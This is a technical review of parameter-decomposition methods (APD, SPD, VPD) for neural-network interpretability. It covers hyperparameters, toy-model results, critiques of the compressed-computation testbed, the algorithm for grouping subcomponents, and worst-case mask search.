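Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these scores matter. They suggest that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions rather than a single correct one. Some disagreement is certainly harmless, because a mechanism of high rank can be split into rank-one pieces in many ways. Grouping the pieces into components should remove this disagreement, yet the similarity of the grouped components was only 0.32. Bushnaq and colleagues had not carefully tuned their grouping method, so this result is inconclusive. In a toy model with a known answer, however, a seed that produces a different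 answer has failed.

### Settings for language models

The VPD paper includes a training recipe based on the authors' experience with language models and toy models. The main run used these values:

| Setting | Value | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Random-mask and worst-case-mask losses | 0.5 each | Keep fixed, to set the scale for the other losses |
| Importance-minimality loss | 0.0002 | Tune carefully |
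| Frequency-minimality loss | 0.0001 | Start at half the importance coefficient |
| Penalty on the Δ-components | 10,000,000 | Raise tenfold at a time until the unmasked error is negligible |
| p | 2, falling to 0.4 | Keep the schedule and tune the importance coefficient instead |
| Learning rate | 0.00005, falling to a tenth of that | Tune carefully |

The SPD paper describes the importance coefficient, β₃, as much more forgiving than APD's k. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues call the importance coefficient one of the most sensitive settings. Both can be true, since k could be even more sensitive, but the second statement is a better guide for anyone starting on a language model. Too high a coefficient makes the decomposition collapse and reconstruct poorly, while too low a value leaves too many subcomponents active at once.

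The frequency-minimality loss also pushes importances down, so raising its coefficient may mean lowering the importance coefficient. If the frequency-minimality coefficient is too low, training tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each doing several unrelated jobs.

The random-mask loss has a different purpose here than in SPD. Worst-case masks provide the stricter test. Random masks mainly keep training from stalling early, but they also keep it from focusing on the worst cases at the expense of typical ones.

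The total loss is a poor guide to whether a run is going well. In the main run it ended at 24.62, of which the penalty on the Δ-components contributed about 24 (0.0000024 × 10,000,000) and the two reconstruction losses together only about 0.4. A large relative change in the reconstruction losses could therefore go unnoticed in the total, so a user has to follow each loss separately.

Lowering p during training (p-annealing) increases the pressure on small importances throughout the run, even though the coefficient stays the same. An importance of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the penalty at p = 2 but about 0.16 at p = 0.4, roughly 1,600 times as much, while an importance of 1 always adds 1. L0 therefore starts high and falls steadily, and early in training the importance-minimality loss predicts the final L0 better than the current L0 does.

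Christensen and Smith had already used a similar schedule for SPD on GPT-2-small, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.1. It starts below 1, so it skips the early phase of VPD's schedule, when p is large.

Before its main run, VPD trains for 400 steps on faithfulness alone. This faithfulness warm-up uses a learning rate of 0.001, 20 times the main run's starting rate. It probably helps by moving most of each original matrix from its Δ-component into the subcomponents, where the learned importances can protect it from random masking. Before any training, the subcomponents' sum is unrelated to the target weights, so each Δ-component has to contain nearly all of the original matrix. Because the Δ-component's causal importance is fixed at 0, random masks would scale almost the entire matrix up and down.

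The main run then took 400,000 steps of 32,768 tokens each. The total, about 13 billion tokens, is a quarter of the number used to train the target model. Repeating a full run for many settings and seeds therefore takes a lot of compute, even for a small language model.

Using less data saves compute but can cause a different failure. Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2-small on two sentences, one of which was "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so few examples, the decomposition can learn a shortcut, such as a few subcomponents in the last layer that write "golf" directly, and store it in weights that the target model does not use on those sentences. Typically, the last layer then has more active subcomponents than necessary, while the other layers have very few.

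To discourage this, they added losses that mask only a random selection of layers and leave the rest of the target model intact. A shortcut in the last layer then often has to work alongside the original weights, which it may disrupt, and is sometimes absent. They gave each partial loss a coefficient of 10 and each of the other reconstruction losses a coefficient of 0.1.

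## Results on toy models with known mechanisms

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on seven small ReLU networks, four of which Braun and colleagues had already decomposed with APD. For each network, Bushnaq and colleagues could work out beforehand what a correct decomposition should contain. Researchers can't do this for a language model, so they mostly check whether the masked network still gives the right output. The VPD paper calls this a necessary but not sufficient condition for a faithful decomposition. With the toy networks, researchers can also compare the decomposition with the expected one. This is a stronger test if the expected decomposition is right, but later work has cast doubt on it for one of the networks.

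### Five features in two dimensions

The first model comes from the 2022 superposition paper by Elhage, Hume and colleagues. It squeezes its input into fewer dimensions and then tries to restore it:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

In the smaller version, the input x has five entries. Each entry is a feature that appears in 5% of inputs, with a random strength between 0 and 1. The matrix W maps x to a vector with two entries, and its transpose maps that vector back to five entries. The larger version stores 40 features in ten dimensions.

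After training, the five columns of W can form a regular pentagon. Braun and colleagues argue that each column is then a mechanism of its own. Suppose that every column has length 1.2, that every bias is −0.445, and that the input contains only feature 1 at full strength. (These numbers are illustrative.) The forward pass goes as follows:

1. W turns the input into its first column.
2. Wᵀ takes the dot product of this vector with all five columns, which gives 1.44, 0.445, −1.165, −1.165 and 0.445.
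3. Adding the bias leaves 0.995 for feature 1 and zero or less for the others.
4. The ReLU outputs 0.995 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest.

Scaling the other four columns by any masks between 0 and 1 does not change the output, because their readings never rise above the bias. Removing the first column eliminates the output. The correct decomposition should therefore have five subcomponents, each holding one column and zeros elsewhere.

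This answer is exact for inputs with one feature. If features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength, the same arithmetic gives 0.445 for feature 2 and 0 for every other feature, so the network's output is wrong and depends on the column of an absent feature. When each feature appears 5% of the time, only about 2.3% of inputs contain two or more features, and not all of those cause this error. The five columns are therefore a good approximation of the network's true mechanisms.

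### Measuring direction and length

Both papers use two measures to compare the learned pieces with the columns of W. For each column of W, they find the piece whose corresponding column points in the most similar direction.

- **Mean max cosine similarity** is the average of these best cosine similarities. A value of 1 means that every column of W has a piece pointing in exactly the same direction.
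- **Mean L2 ratio** is the length of the matching piece's column divided by the length of the column of W, averaged over all columns. A value below 1 means that the pieces are too small.

If a column of W is (3, 4) and the matching piece holds (2.7, 3.6), the cosine similarity is 1 and the length ratio is 0.9.

| Model | SPD cosine | SPD length ratio | APD cosine | APD length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
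| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 1.000 | 1.010 | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | 1.000 | 0.992 | not reported | not reported |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | 1.000 | 1.031 | not reported | not reported |

APD's directions were already nearly right. A cosine of 0.996 is an angle of about 5 degrees, and one that rounds to 1.000 is an angle of less than 2 degrees. SPD improves more on length, where it almost eliminates the shrinkage. In the last model, its pieces are about 3% too long. This excess is probably systematic, since the reported standard deviation is only 0.001, but it is still smaller than either of APD's errors.

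The two measures cannot detect every mistake. A single component equal to the whole of W would match every column perfectly and score 1 on both, without separating anything. APD's components can have any rank, so its scores mean little without plots of the components. SPD's scores are more informative because its subcomponents are rank-one matrices, whose columns all lie along one line. In the five-feature model, the columns of W form a pentagon and no two lie along the same line, so five perfect matches need five different subcomponents. A subcomponent could still contain small amounts of its direction in other columns without affecting either score, but the SPD paper's plots for this model show no sign of that.

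### Adding a matrix that does nothing

Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix between the two uses of W:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b)

This tests the claim that decomposing weights avoids feature splitting. The expected answer is two subcomponents for the identity matrix, because its rank is two and the network treats all five features in the same way, by copying the two-dimensional vector that contains them. A method that looks for sparsely used pieces might instead return five, one for each feature.

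The pentagon shows why five pieces would be worse. Let w₁ to w₅ be unit vectors along its five directions. The matrix wᵢwᵢᵀ keeps only the part of a vector along wᵢ, and the five such matrices add up to 2.5 times the identity, so a decomposition with one piece per feature has to scale each matrix by 0.4. When only feature 1 is present, its own piece passes on just 40% of the signal and the other four have to supply the rest, so all five are important. A split along two perpendicular directions never needs more than two pieces.

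SPD found the expected answer. In the five-feature model, it made 18 of the 20 subcomponents available for the identity matrix negligibly small. The other two added up to the identity, and five more subcomponents matched the columns of W. In the larger model, SPD found 40 subcomponents for W and ten for the identity matrix.

APD failed on these models, but Bushnaq and colleagues give no scores or plots for the failed runs. It is unclear whether APD split the identity matrix, merged it with the features or failed in some other way. The result for SPD is well documented, but it covers only a linear map in two or ten dimensions. Feature splitting is harder to test in a nonlinear layer, because it is less clear how many pieces there should be.

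### One hundred functions with fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues designed the next model to study networks that compute more functions than they have neurons, which they call compressed computation. Its input has 100 features, each present 1% of the time with a value between −1 and 1. The network processes it in four steps:

1. A fixed random matrix gives each feature its own direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions.
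2. The matrix W_in reads from this space into 50 ReLU neurons.
3. The matrix W_out writes the neurons' activity back into the same space, where the network adds it to the original vector. (This addition is called a residual connection.)
4. The transpose of the fixed matrix reads off 100 outputs.

Training asks for the output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for every feature. The residual connection supplies xᵢ, which leaves 100 ReLU functions for 50 neurons.

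The simplest strategy would give one neuron to each of 50 features and ignore the other 50. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6, because ReLU(x) is zero for half of the inputs and its square averages 1/3 over the rest. Averaged over all 100 features, the error is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network has a lower error and treats all features about equally, with several neurons contributing to each.

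Bushnaq and colleagues therefore expected 100 subcomponents in W_in, one for each feature. To check this, they used the neuron contribution, a measure from the APD paper that multiplies how strongly a neuron reads feature i by how strongly it affects output i. They computed this for every neuron and feature in the target model, then again with a single subcomponent in place of W_in.

The two sets of numbers match closely for all 100 features. When the input contains one feature with a value of 0.75, only that feature's subcomponent has a high importance in W_in. W_in has 50 rows and therefore a rank of at most 50, so SPD found twice as many pieces as a standard factorisation could.

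APD's result for the same network was less clean. Braun and colleagues tested it by removing half of the components at random. The output usually changed little if they kept the components responsible for the features in the input, but the error rose sharply if they removed those too. However, both tests produced two clusters of errors instead of one, because some components also helped compute a second feature. SPD's importances show no such overlap.

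*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) repeated the experiment with a later variant that decomposes only the parts of the network used on a chosen set of inputs. With all inputs, it again gave 100 mechanisms in W_in. With three chosen features, it gave exactly three, even though more subcomponents were available, which makes it less likely that the method simply uses as many subcomponents as the user allows. It also converged in about 500 steps instead of 2,500.

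### The dispute over the output matrix

SPD and APD decompose W_out differently. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret SPD's 50 subcomponents as one mechanism of rank 50. APD had split the matrix into 100 parts, roughly one for each feature. Bushnaq and colleagues believe APD's split was wrong and blame its setting for k.

The neuron contributions cannot settle the question, because they are computed from the whole of W_out. Bushnaq and colleagues instead cite SPD's cleaner separation of the features, its smaller shrinkage, and its better match with their unpublished theory of computation in superposition.

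There is also a more direct argument for SPD's answer, which a network with two neurons and three features can illustrate. Suppose feature A activates the neurons in the pattern (1, 0), B in the pattern (0, 1), and C in the pattern (1, 1). Let the output matrix have these rows:

| Output | Weight from neuron 1 | Weight from neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| B | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 |

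When only A is present, the outputs are 2/3, −1/3 and 1/3. The last two are interference, and there is no later ReLU to remove them. They are errors on the task, but the decomposition must reproduce them because it has to match the target model's output. If each output has its own piece, all three pieces are therefore important when only A is present. A decomposition into any two rank-one matrices with the same sum would need at most two pieces.

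The input matrix's 100 feature directions are linearly independent in a space of 1,000 dimensions, so for each feature there is a row V whose product with every other feature direction is zero. A subcomponent with this row contributes nothing when its feature is absent. The space of neuron activations has only 50 dimensions, so it cannot contain 100 such rows.

This is a good reason not to split W_out into 100 pieces, but it does not show that W_out is a single mechanism. In the example, one could also split the matrix by neuron. Feature A activates only the first neuron, so it would need only the piece that reads from that neuron. B would also need one piece and C would need both, so on average fewer pieces would be active than if both always were.

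The same could hold for the real network, where a split by neuron would also give 50 pieces. If a typical feature leaves many neurons inactive, this split has a lower importance penalty than a block in which all 50 pieces are always on. The SPD paper describes the pieces as always active together in one passage, but in another says only that many of them seem to be active. It compares the pieces with the input features but not with the neurons, so it is hard to tell which description fits better.

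### Does the network compute in superposition?

The expected answer for this network was based on the assumption that it computes 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) argue that the network does something else in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. They first presented the result in a June 2025 post with the same title, and the SPD paper refers to it in a footnote.

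Their argument starts from the fixed random matrix. Its 100 directions are nearly perpendicular, but not quite. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 in size. The residual connection therefore returns each feature together with small amounts of the others. If feature 7 has a value of 1 and overlaps with feature 12 by 0.03, the network gets 0.03 at output 12 before the neurons have done anything, and the neurons have to subtract it. Their real task is thus

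ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a mixing matrix that contains these corrections.

One would expect the corrections to make the task harder. But Bhagat and colleagues found that the network's advantage over the simple strategy comes from them:

- When they set M to zero, the trained network no longer beat the loss of 0.083 on sparse inputs.
- When they increased the size of M's entries from zero to about 0.03, the loss fell steadily.
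- When they took a network trained with M and continued its training without M, its loss immediately went back to that of the simple strategy.

The neurons also read and write mostly within the 50 dimensions where M has its largest effects. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain how the network works, which is why their title includes the word "probably". A solution they built from M alone beat the simple strategy and showed a similar pattern of losses, but it did worse than the trained network.

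SPD's decomposition still describes how the network's weights are used, but this finding changes what the decomposition is evidence for. W_in splits into 100 pieces because the features have linearly independent directions and the network responds to all of them. A network that used the same features for a very different purpose could give the same 100 pieces, whereas one that ignored half of them should give only 50. Finding 100 pieces therefore shows which inputs matter to the neurons, but does not confirm that the network computes 100 separate functions.

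The finding also weakens one of the arguments about W_out. Bushnaq and colleagues counted the result in SPD's favour because it matched a theory of computation in superposition. If the network does not compute in superposition, the match may be a coincidence.

A better test model is now available. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily, so ignoring any feature raises the loss sharply. Their network learned only half of the 100 features with the squared error, but learned all of them about equally well with the fourth power. Its fourth-power loss was far lower than what ignoring half of the features would give.

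They also worked out how this network does it. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of ten to twelve features. The output matrix then identifies the feature from its set of neurons. To test this, they moved the activity caused by one feature onto another feature's neurons, and the strongest output was always the second feature's. A description using only three numbers and the list of which neurons belong to which feature comes within about 13% of the trained network's loss.

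Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use the network to test APD and SPD. The network could also help settle the dispute over W_out. A feature with a positive value activates only its own five to seven neurons, so a split by neuron would need five to seven output pieces for that feature, while a single block would need 50. If SPD works as intended, it should find the split by neuron.

### Two and three layers

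The last two models spread the same task over several layers, so neurons in different layers help compute the same function. Each layer reads from the 1,000-dimensional space and adds its result back to it.

| Layers | Features | Neurons per layer | Pieces in each input matrix | Output pieces, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 102 | 17 | 102 | 51 |

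The results match what Bushnaq and colleagues expected. In every input matrix, one subcomponent matters for each feature. The output subcomponents of all layers are active together, and the authors interpret them as one mechanism that spans the whole network. An input matrix in the three-layer model has a rank of at most 17, and SPD splits it into six times that many subcomponents.

APD had worked on models with two layers but not three. Even in the two-layer model, more of its components handled two features at once than in the one-layer model.

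In SPD's two-layer result, the subcomponents' neuron contributions are systematically a little larger than the target model's, the flaw mentioned earlier. One possible cause is that the measure takes the maximum over all subcomponents, which could push it upwards. Another is that random masks shrink a subcomponent slightly whenever its importance is below 1, and training may compensate by making it larger. With an importance of 0.9, for example, a subcomponent about 5% too large would give the smallest average squared error if nothing else constrained it. But both causes should also affect the three-layer model, where the contributions match without any skew, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

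The skew is small and does not change which piece belongs to which feature. But the skew and the sensitivity to random seeds make these two models weaker evidence than the one-layer result. Bhagat and colleagues analysed only the one-layer network. The deeper networks have the same task, fixed random matrix and residual connection, so their neurons may also be exploiting the mixing matrix.

### Can SPD find anything except a basis or a whole map?

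One reader of the online post presenting SPD objected that the faithfulness loss allows only two results for any weight matrix. If the matrix has enough rows or columns to give every feature its own independent direction, SPD finds exactly those directions. Otherwise, it returns the matrix as one undivided linear map. The one-layer network seems to show both results. SPD recovers the 100 input directions in W_in, which were easy to separate in 1,000 dimensions, but it leaves W_out whole, although the interesting computation was supposed to be there.

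The reader also thought that a matrix could not have more subcomponents in regular use than the larger of its two dimensions. SPD would then be unable to decompose a layer that handles 500 concepts with matrices of 100 by 200. The reader argued that in superposition several computations share the same weights, so their components should add up to more than the network's weights.

One of the authors replied that this overlooks the nonlinear functions between the matrices. SPD leaves a matrix whole when the network applies it as one linear map, but will usually split it into many pieces if a ReLU follows and switches on and off. He considered SPD's result for W_out correct, because reading each result out separately would add a lot of noise. He had made the same mistake in his earlier theoretical work until a colleague corrected it. As for shared weights, the components in his theory of superposition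 do add up to the network's weights. They interfere because one component's weights also respond to activations meant for another, which does not require the sum to be larger.

On the limit to the number of pieces, the author is right in principle. Take the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), followed by a ReLU, and suppose that the inputs are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). The matrix is the sum of three rank-one pieces:

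- the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0);
- the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (−1, 0);
- the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 1).

The input (1, 0) needs only the first piece. The second piece produces −1 at the second neuron, which the ReLU turns into 0, and the third produces nothing. Each of the other two inputs also needs just one piece. A 2-by-2 matrix can therefore have three subcomponents in regular use.

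However, SPD's losses do not favour this decomposition over one with two pieces. The first two pieces add up to a rank-one matrix, and if that matrix replaces them, each input still needs one piece, so the importance-minimality loss is the same. (VPD's extra penalty on frequently used subcomponents would favour the three pieces.) The example therefore shows that SPD's losses permit more pieces than the larger dimension, but not that training will find them.

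The author conceded that no toy model in the paper demonstrates this directly. He mentioned that decomposing a tiny language model produced far more pieces than the larger dimension, but he called the result very preliminary and advised against relying on it. He also agreed that the compressed-computation model was a worse testbed than he and his colleagues had hoped.

All seven toy results are compatible with the objection, because a method with exactly the limits that the reader described would have produced the same results. The superposition models have one column of W for each feature, and the input matrices of the other three have 1,000 columns for about 100 features, so in each case SPD could recover an exact set of independent directions. It left the identity matrices and the output matrices whole. The experiments do show that training with random masks can find up to six times as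 many pieces as a matrix's rank, at nearly the right size, and that it does not break up a linear map just because many features pass through it. Both were open questions after APD.

Testing those limits requires a layer that responds separately to more features than it has input dimensions or output dimensions. One example from the discussion is a layer that recognises more pairs of words than it has dimensions. The author expected SPD to find one input subcomponent for each pair. None of the seven models contains such a layer, and neither does the main network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, whose input matrix has 100 columns for its 100 features.

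## Grouping subcomponents into larger components

If a mechanism has a rank above one or spans several matrices, SPD splits it into several subcomponents, which someone then has to group back together. In the one-layer toy network, SPD splits the output matrix, which is probably one mechanism, into 50 arbitrary subcomponents. In the three-layer network, each of the 102 features has one subcomponent in each of three input matrices, so 306 subcomponents make up 102 mechanisms.

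The SPD paper has no procedure for grouping subcomponents into larger components. Bushnaq and colleagues already knew which subcomponents belonged together in their toy models, so they left an explicit algorithm for future work. The VPD paper provides one.

### The description-length objective

The algorithm sorts the subcomponents into k groups, with each subcomponent in exactly one group. Its only data are the causal importances from the finished decomposition, which it rounds to 0 if they are at most 0.01 and to 1 otherwise. A group counts as important at a token if at least one of its members does. The cost of a grouping is

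L_MDL = Σᵢ sᵢ · ( log₂ k + α · rᵢ )

- sᵢ is the number of tokens in the sample at which group i is important.
- log₂ k is the number of bits needed to name one of the k groups.
- rᵢ is the group's rank added up over all its matrices, which the algorithm approximates by the number of subcomponents in the group.
- α sets how much rank matters compared with names.

This applies the minimum description length idea from APD after training. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the two terms by imagining different recipients of an explanation. Someone who already has the full list of groups only needs the names of the groups in use at each token. Someone who receives the explanation of a single token without the list needs the matrices themselves, and the length of that message grows with their rank.

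As in APD, larger groups reduce the number of bits needed to name the active components but can increase their total rank. If all 50 output pieces are on for every input, naming them separately among the network's 150 subcomponents takes 50 × 7.2, or about 361 bits per input. Naming them as one group among 101 takes 6.7 bits. The total rank is 50 either way, so grouping them gives a shorter description for any α.

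### Merging groups one pair at a time

There are far too many possible groupings to compare them all. The algorithm therefore starts with every subcomponent in its own group and proceeds as follows:

1. For every pair of groups, count the tokens at which both are important.
2. Calculate how much merging each pair would change the cost.
3. Rank the pairs from best to worst and pick one at random, with a strong preference for the top of the list.
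4. Merge the pair, and repeat until only one group is left.
5. Go back to the step at which merging stopped lowering the cost, and keep the groups from that step.

The algorithm chooses which pair to merge with some randomness because always merging the best pair can lead to a grouping that no single merge improves, even though better groupings exist. With the published setting and thousands of subcomponents, it picks the best pair about 18% of the time and one of the best five about 63% of the time.

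The published formula for the second step mistakenly uses the same symbol, s_ij, for the number of tokens at which both groups are important and the number at which the merged group is important. A merged group is important whenever either part is, so its count should be sᵢ + sⱼ − s_ij. As written, the formula would favour merging groups that are never used together. The paper's rule for choosing α follows from the corrected count, so the mistake is probably only in the notation.

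### An example with four subcomponents

Suppose that A and B are important at the same 40 tokens. C is important at 40 tokens, 20 of which it shares with A and B. D is important at 20 other tokens, always alone. With α = 2, taking the best merge each time gives these costs:

| Groups | Cost of names | Cost of rank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 140 × 2 = 280 | 2 × 140 = 280 | 560 |
| AB, C, D | 100 × 1.585 = 158.5 | 2 × 140 = 280 | 438.5 |
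| ABC, D | 80 × 1 = 80 | 2 × 200 = 400 | 480 |
| ABCD | 0 | 2 × 320 = 640 | 640 |

Merging A and B saves 121.5 bits and adds no bits for rank, because every token that needs one also needs the other. Adding C would shorten the names further, but the group would then count as rank three at all 60 tokens that need any of its members, including 20 that need only C and 20 that need only A and B. This would increase the total number of bits, so the algorithm keeps AB, C and D as separate components.

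C joins A and B when α is below about 1.3, and all four form one group when α is below about 0.67, even though D never works with the others.

### Choosing α

For two rank-one pieces that are important equally often, let c be the share of one piece's tokens at which the other is important too. When there are many groups, APD's break-even point can be rewritten in terms of c, so that merging the two lowers the cost if

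α < c / (1 − c) · log₂(k) / 2

A researcher can therefore choose how often two pieces should occur together before they merge, and calculate α from that. For the 9,972 alive subcomponents in the VPD paper's language model, merging at c = 0.5 requires an α of about 6.6, and merging at c = 0.9 requires about 60.

The rule doesn't hold when one piece is much more common than the other. Suppose one is important at 10,000 tokens and the other at only 100 of those. Merging them saves 100 names, or about 1,330 bits, but counts the rare piece at 9,900 tokens where it isn't important. The two would merge only if α were below about 0.13. Keeping them separate is sensible, but the list of groups then doesn't show that the rare piece is important only at tokens where the common one is too.

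Bushnaq and colleagues did not search carefully for the best α. They also rarely used clustering in their analyses, because they could usually interpret single subcomponents. The paper's other results therefore provide little evidence about how good the groups are.

### Co-activation compared with gradients

The description-length objective and the later *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* both group subcomponents that are important at the same time. The clustering method links subcomponents by the Pearson correlation of their importances, which measures whether they rise and fall together. It recovered the known mechanisms in synthetic models. In small language models, it found groups spanning several layers that seemed to track, for example, verb tense or the main entities in a text. However, a subcomponent that is always fully on has a constant importance, so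 its correlation with anything else is undefined. The clustering method would therefore need to handle an always-active matrix, such as the one with 50 subcomponents, separately, whereas the description-length objective merges its subcomponents at once.

One could instead group subcomponents by their effect on the output. William Mayner compared the two approaches in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* (2026), an unreviewed experiment write-up shared on a Goodfire site. Mayner left the trained decompositions unchanged and varied only the similarity measure used for grouping, testing ten in all.

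The main candidate was a similarity measure based on Fisher information, which describes how much a model's output distribution shifts when its weights change slightly. Under this measure, two subcomponents are similar if small changes to them push the output in the same direction. K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, approximates the same information but also accounts for the activations entering each layer. Before running the test, Mayner registered the predictions that Fisher similarity would recover known mechanisms better than co-activation and would at least match K-FAC.

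The test used 20 decompositions of toy networks, 15 made with SPD and five with VPD. Mayner scored each grouping against the known mechanisms using the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. A separate score, the AUC, is the probability that two pieces of the same mechanism get a higher similarity than two pieces of different mechanisms, so 0.5 is chance.

| Similarity measure | Rand index | AUC |
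|---|---|---|
| Co-activation, importances not rounded | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| Co-activation, rounded at 0.1 | 0.976 | 0.997 |
| Co-activation, rounded at 0.01 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| K-FAC | 0.248 | 0.942 |
| Random shuffling | −0.001 | 0.501 |
| Fisher | −0.012 | 0.422 |

Both predictions failed. Fisher similarity did no better than shuffling and worse than K-FAC. K-FAC had a high AUC but did not produce good groups, perhaps because pairs from different mechanisms far outnumber pairs from the same mechanism. With 200 pieces in 100 mechanisms of two, there are 100 correct pairs and 19,800 wrong ones, so mistaking 5% of the wrong pairs for correct ones gives 990 false matches.

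The row for rounding at 0.01 matters most for VPD, because its grouping algorithm uses that threshold by default. Rounding at 0.01 treats an importance of 0.02, which may be noise, the same as an importance of 1. The confidence interval for the loss compared with unrounded importances runs from 0 to 0.68, so the size of the problem is very uncertain, but a higher threshold would be easy to try.

These toy networks are an easy test for co-activation. Their features appear rarely and independently, so the pieces that serve one feature are important together, and seldom at the same time as pieces that serve another. Mayner also gave every method the correct number of groups for the main score, so the result does not test VPD's rule for when to stop merging.

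On a separate set of 27 artificial decompositions with planted groups, Fisher similarity scored 0.36 and co-activation scored about 0. But co-activation did not distinguish correct pairs from wrong ones on this set even before grouping, and Mayner had decided in advance not to count a win over a baseline that fails in this way. The result still shows that gradients can contain information about groups when the learned importances do not.

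Mayner next used VPD's language model, where nobody knows the correct groups. The original plan required test documents not used to form the groups, but the dataset does not record which document each passage came from. Mayner therefore wrote a new protocol that split the data by sequence, and fixed it before computing any test results. Mayner measured how much the model's predictions change when only some of the groups remain, averaged over a range of sizes. Co-activation gave the smallest change. A control that ignored the direction of the gradients came second, ahead of Fisher, K-FAC and another gradient-based measure.

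The groups also differed in how much they mattered for particular predictions. One test used the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", with "her" as the next word. Running only the selected co-activation groups restored 99.9% of the log-probability lost by switching everything off, while the K-FAC groups restored 0.1%. However, removing the co-activation groups also harmed predictions on unrelated text more, so they may matter partly because they contain parts that the model needs for all text.

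### Circuits that span several tokens

VPD's algorithm counts two pieces as working together only if they are important at the same token. This is a poor fit for attention, because an attention layer compares a query computed at the current token with keys computed at that token and earlier ones. For example, an induction head continues a repeated sequence. In "Tom Reed met Ann. Tom", it attends from the second "Tom" to "Reed", the word that followed the first "Tom", and predicts "Reed" again.

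The query subcomponent acts at the second "Tom" and the key subcomponent acts at "Reed". Neither is useful without the other, but if they are never important at the same token, c is 0 and no positive α satisfies the merging rule. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The algorithm could still group the query subcomponent with others that act at the second "Tom", and the key subcomponent with others that act at "Reed", which would split one circuit into two groups.

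Counting over whole sequences instead of single tokens would detect the pair, but it would also link many other pieces. A piece that is important at 1% of tokens, independently of its neighbours, is important somewhere in 99.4% of sequences of 512 tokens, so almost all such pieces would seem to work together. A better count would probably have to follow the attention pattern and match each query with the tokens it attends to.

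### Grouping after training

SPD and VPD mask subcomponents separately because the groups do not exist yet during training. This is stricter than masking a whole component at once. If 50 unimportant subcomponents shared one mask, they would need testing only along a line of mask values, instead of throughout a 50-dimensional box.

Grouping the pieces later does not undo this. If the algorithm merges the two pieces from the earlier example, which add +1 and −1 to the same output, the group counts as important because its members do, although removing the whole group would be harmless. Bushnaq and colleagues call this assumption conservative, because pieces that can be removed in any combination can also be removed as a group, while a removable group may contain pieces that can't be removed separately. A researcher would have to remeasure the importance of the whole group to find out that it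 can be removed.

They suggest forming the groups during training, so that subcomponents in the same group could share a mask. This might give shorter descriptions, but it would also make the test easier to pass. If two unrelated subcomponents were grouped early on, training would never test one without the other, and errors that separate masks would expose could go undetected.

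## Testing a decomposition with worst-case masks

A causal importance is a claim about every allowed combination of masks, but SPD trains on only a random sample of them. Bushnaq and colleagues found that random samples were enough for many toy models. On language models, they found allowed masks that did more damage than random ones, and concluded that they had underestimated how much the worst cases matter. VPD therefore searches for harmful masks during training and penalises the errors they cause.

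### How random masks miss a bad decomposition

The spurious decomposition of the copying network, with one subcomponent for each of four common directions, has an average squared error of 1/6 under random masks and 1 under the worst masks. Only a few masks affect the output on any one input, but random draws still seldom come near the worst case. For the input (1, 0), only about one draw in 730 moves the output more than 0.9 from the correct answer. If a network had ten separate flaws like this, the chance that a single draw would come that close to the worst case for all ten would be less than 1 in 10²⁸. VPD's main run covered about 13 billion tokens, so it would almost certainly never include such a draw.

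Errors can also cancel out under random masks. Suppose 1,000 unneeded subcomponents each shift an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Random masks remove part of every shift, but the removed parts mostly cancel, so the average squared error is only 0.0083. A mask that removes only the downward shifts changes the output by 5, for a squared error of 25, which is 3,000 times the average. This ratio grows in proportion to the number of subcomponents.

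### Searching for the worst masks

VPD computes masks with the same formula as SPD, m = g + (1 − g) · r, but it chooses some of the r values by gradient ascent to increase the error. After each step, it sets any r below 0 to 0 and any r above 1 to 1, which keeps the masks within their allowed range. The search cannot change the mask of a subcomponent whose importance, g, is 1, but it can set the masks of the Δ-components anywhere from 0 to 1 because their importance is always 0.

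In the copying network, three r values affect the output for the input (1, 0). Two of them control the copying pieces at 45 and 135 degrees, and the third controls a piece that subtracts the first coordinate. If each step moves an r value by half its gradient, a search could go as follows:

| Step | r for 45 degrees | r for 135 degrees | r for the subtracting piece | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
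| Start | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Three steps are enough to reach the worst case, where the subtracting piece cancels the whole output.

A language model has far more masks, and a new search for every batch would take many steps. VPD instead keeps the r values from one training step to the next:

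1. Load a new batch of text, run the target model and predict the importances.
2. Take the r values left over from the previous batch. Each token position in each of the 64 sequences has its own value for every subcomponent and Δ-component.
3. Run the masked network, measure how far its predictions are from the target model's, and move the r values to increase the difference. Do this twice.
4. Run the masked network a third time. Use the gradients to adjust the subcomponents and the importance predictor so that the difference falls, and to adjust the r values so that it rises.
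5. Keep the r values for the next batch.

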